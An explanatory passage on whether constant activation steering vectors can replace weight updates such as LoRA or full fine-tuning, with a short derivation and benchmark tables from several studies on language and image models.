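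Attention supplied most of the information about the individual prompt. When the researchers made the image tokens attend to the unsteered model's representations of the text, the vectors kept only 20.5 percent of their gain in rendering words.

In all these cases, the added vector is the same for every prompt, but the model's behavior still depends on the prompt. An input-independent shift in hidden states therefore describes what the intervention added, not what the resulting model can do, which also depends on the mechanisms the vector activates.

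### When a vector can replace a weight update

Adila and colleagues worked out when a small change in activations has the same effect as a small change in weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W. Adding Δh to the input changes the result by WΔh, while adding ΔW to the weights changes it by ΔWh. The two interventions are interchangeable at that point if

WΔh = ΔWh.

ΔWh usually varies with h, so the required Δh does too. A constant vector can match the weight update exactly only if ΔWh is the same for every relevant input.

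The researchers compared constant vectors in every layer with full fine-tuning on six tests of reasoning and question answering. They also tested a rank-one version, in which the direction of the shift is fixed but its size depends on the hidden state. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points:

| Model | Constant vectors | Rank-one version |
|---|---|---|
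| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.4 | −2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −0.9 |

Constant vectors came fairly close to full fine-tuning in all four models. Letting the vector's size vary closed most of the gap in Gemma but did not help the smaller Llama model. A rank-eight version, which can also vary the direction, came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average.

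The averages hide large differences between tasks. In Qwen3-4B, constant vectors matched full fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, scoring 37.1 percent against 37.0. On ListOps, which requires the model to connect distant parts of a long input, they scored 65.3 percent against 77.1 for full fine-tuning. The rank-eight version reached 74.0 percent, but the rank-one version, which changes only the size of a fixed shift, did no better than a constant vector.

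Even a shift that depends on the hidden state can differ from a weight update. A layer adds the output of its feed-forward step to what was already in the residual stream. The sum is 3 if the stream contains 3 and the step adds 0, or if the stream contains 1 and the step adds 2. An intervention on the sum must have the same effect in both cases, but a weight update that doubles the step's output gives 3 in the first case and 5 in the second. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, so the two parts are often easier to separate than in this example.

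Kunda and colleagues compared weight updates with constant vectors derived from them. They trained LoRA updates for three styles of writing: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They then combined the styles, either by adding the weight updates together or by adding the vectors. The table shows how often the answers had the requested styles:

| Model | Weight updates | Vectors in one layer | Vectors in every layer |
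|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.4% | 55.4% | 76.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 40.7% | 32.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Comparing the weight updates with vectors in one layer favors the updates, because they acted in every layer. Using vectors in every layer closed much of the gap in Qwen but made Mistral worse. The differences were greatest for analogies, which appeared in 77.5 percent of Mistral's answers with the weight updates and in 0.3 percent with vectors in every layer. The same method produced analogies in 69.8 percent of Qwen's answers, so the need to fit an analogy to the question does not alone explain the failure in Mistral.

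Despite these failures, a different constant vector might have worked. Kunda and colleagues computed their vectors by averaging rather than training them to produce the styles. Averaged vectors did worse than trained ones in Wang and colleagues' study and in Meral and colleagues' image generators. A fair test of whether a constant shift is sufficient therefore requires searching for the best one.

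Meral and colleagues ran such a search for a different kind of training, which taught image generators to draw unfamiliar people or objects. For six fictional people, the best constant vectors recovered 68 to 83 percent of the improvement in likeness, and a LoRA update with the same number of trainable values recovered more. But after reinforcement learning, a LoRA update of that size had no clear advantage over the vectors in any of the models tested. Constant vectors came closer to replacing weight updates when training improved the use of existing abilities than when it taught a new person's appearance.
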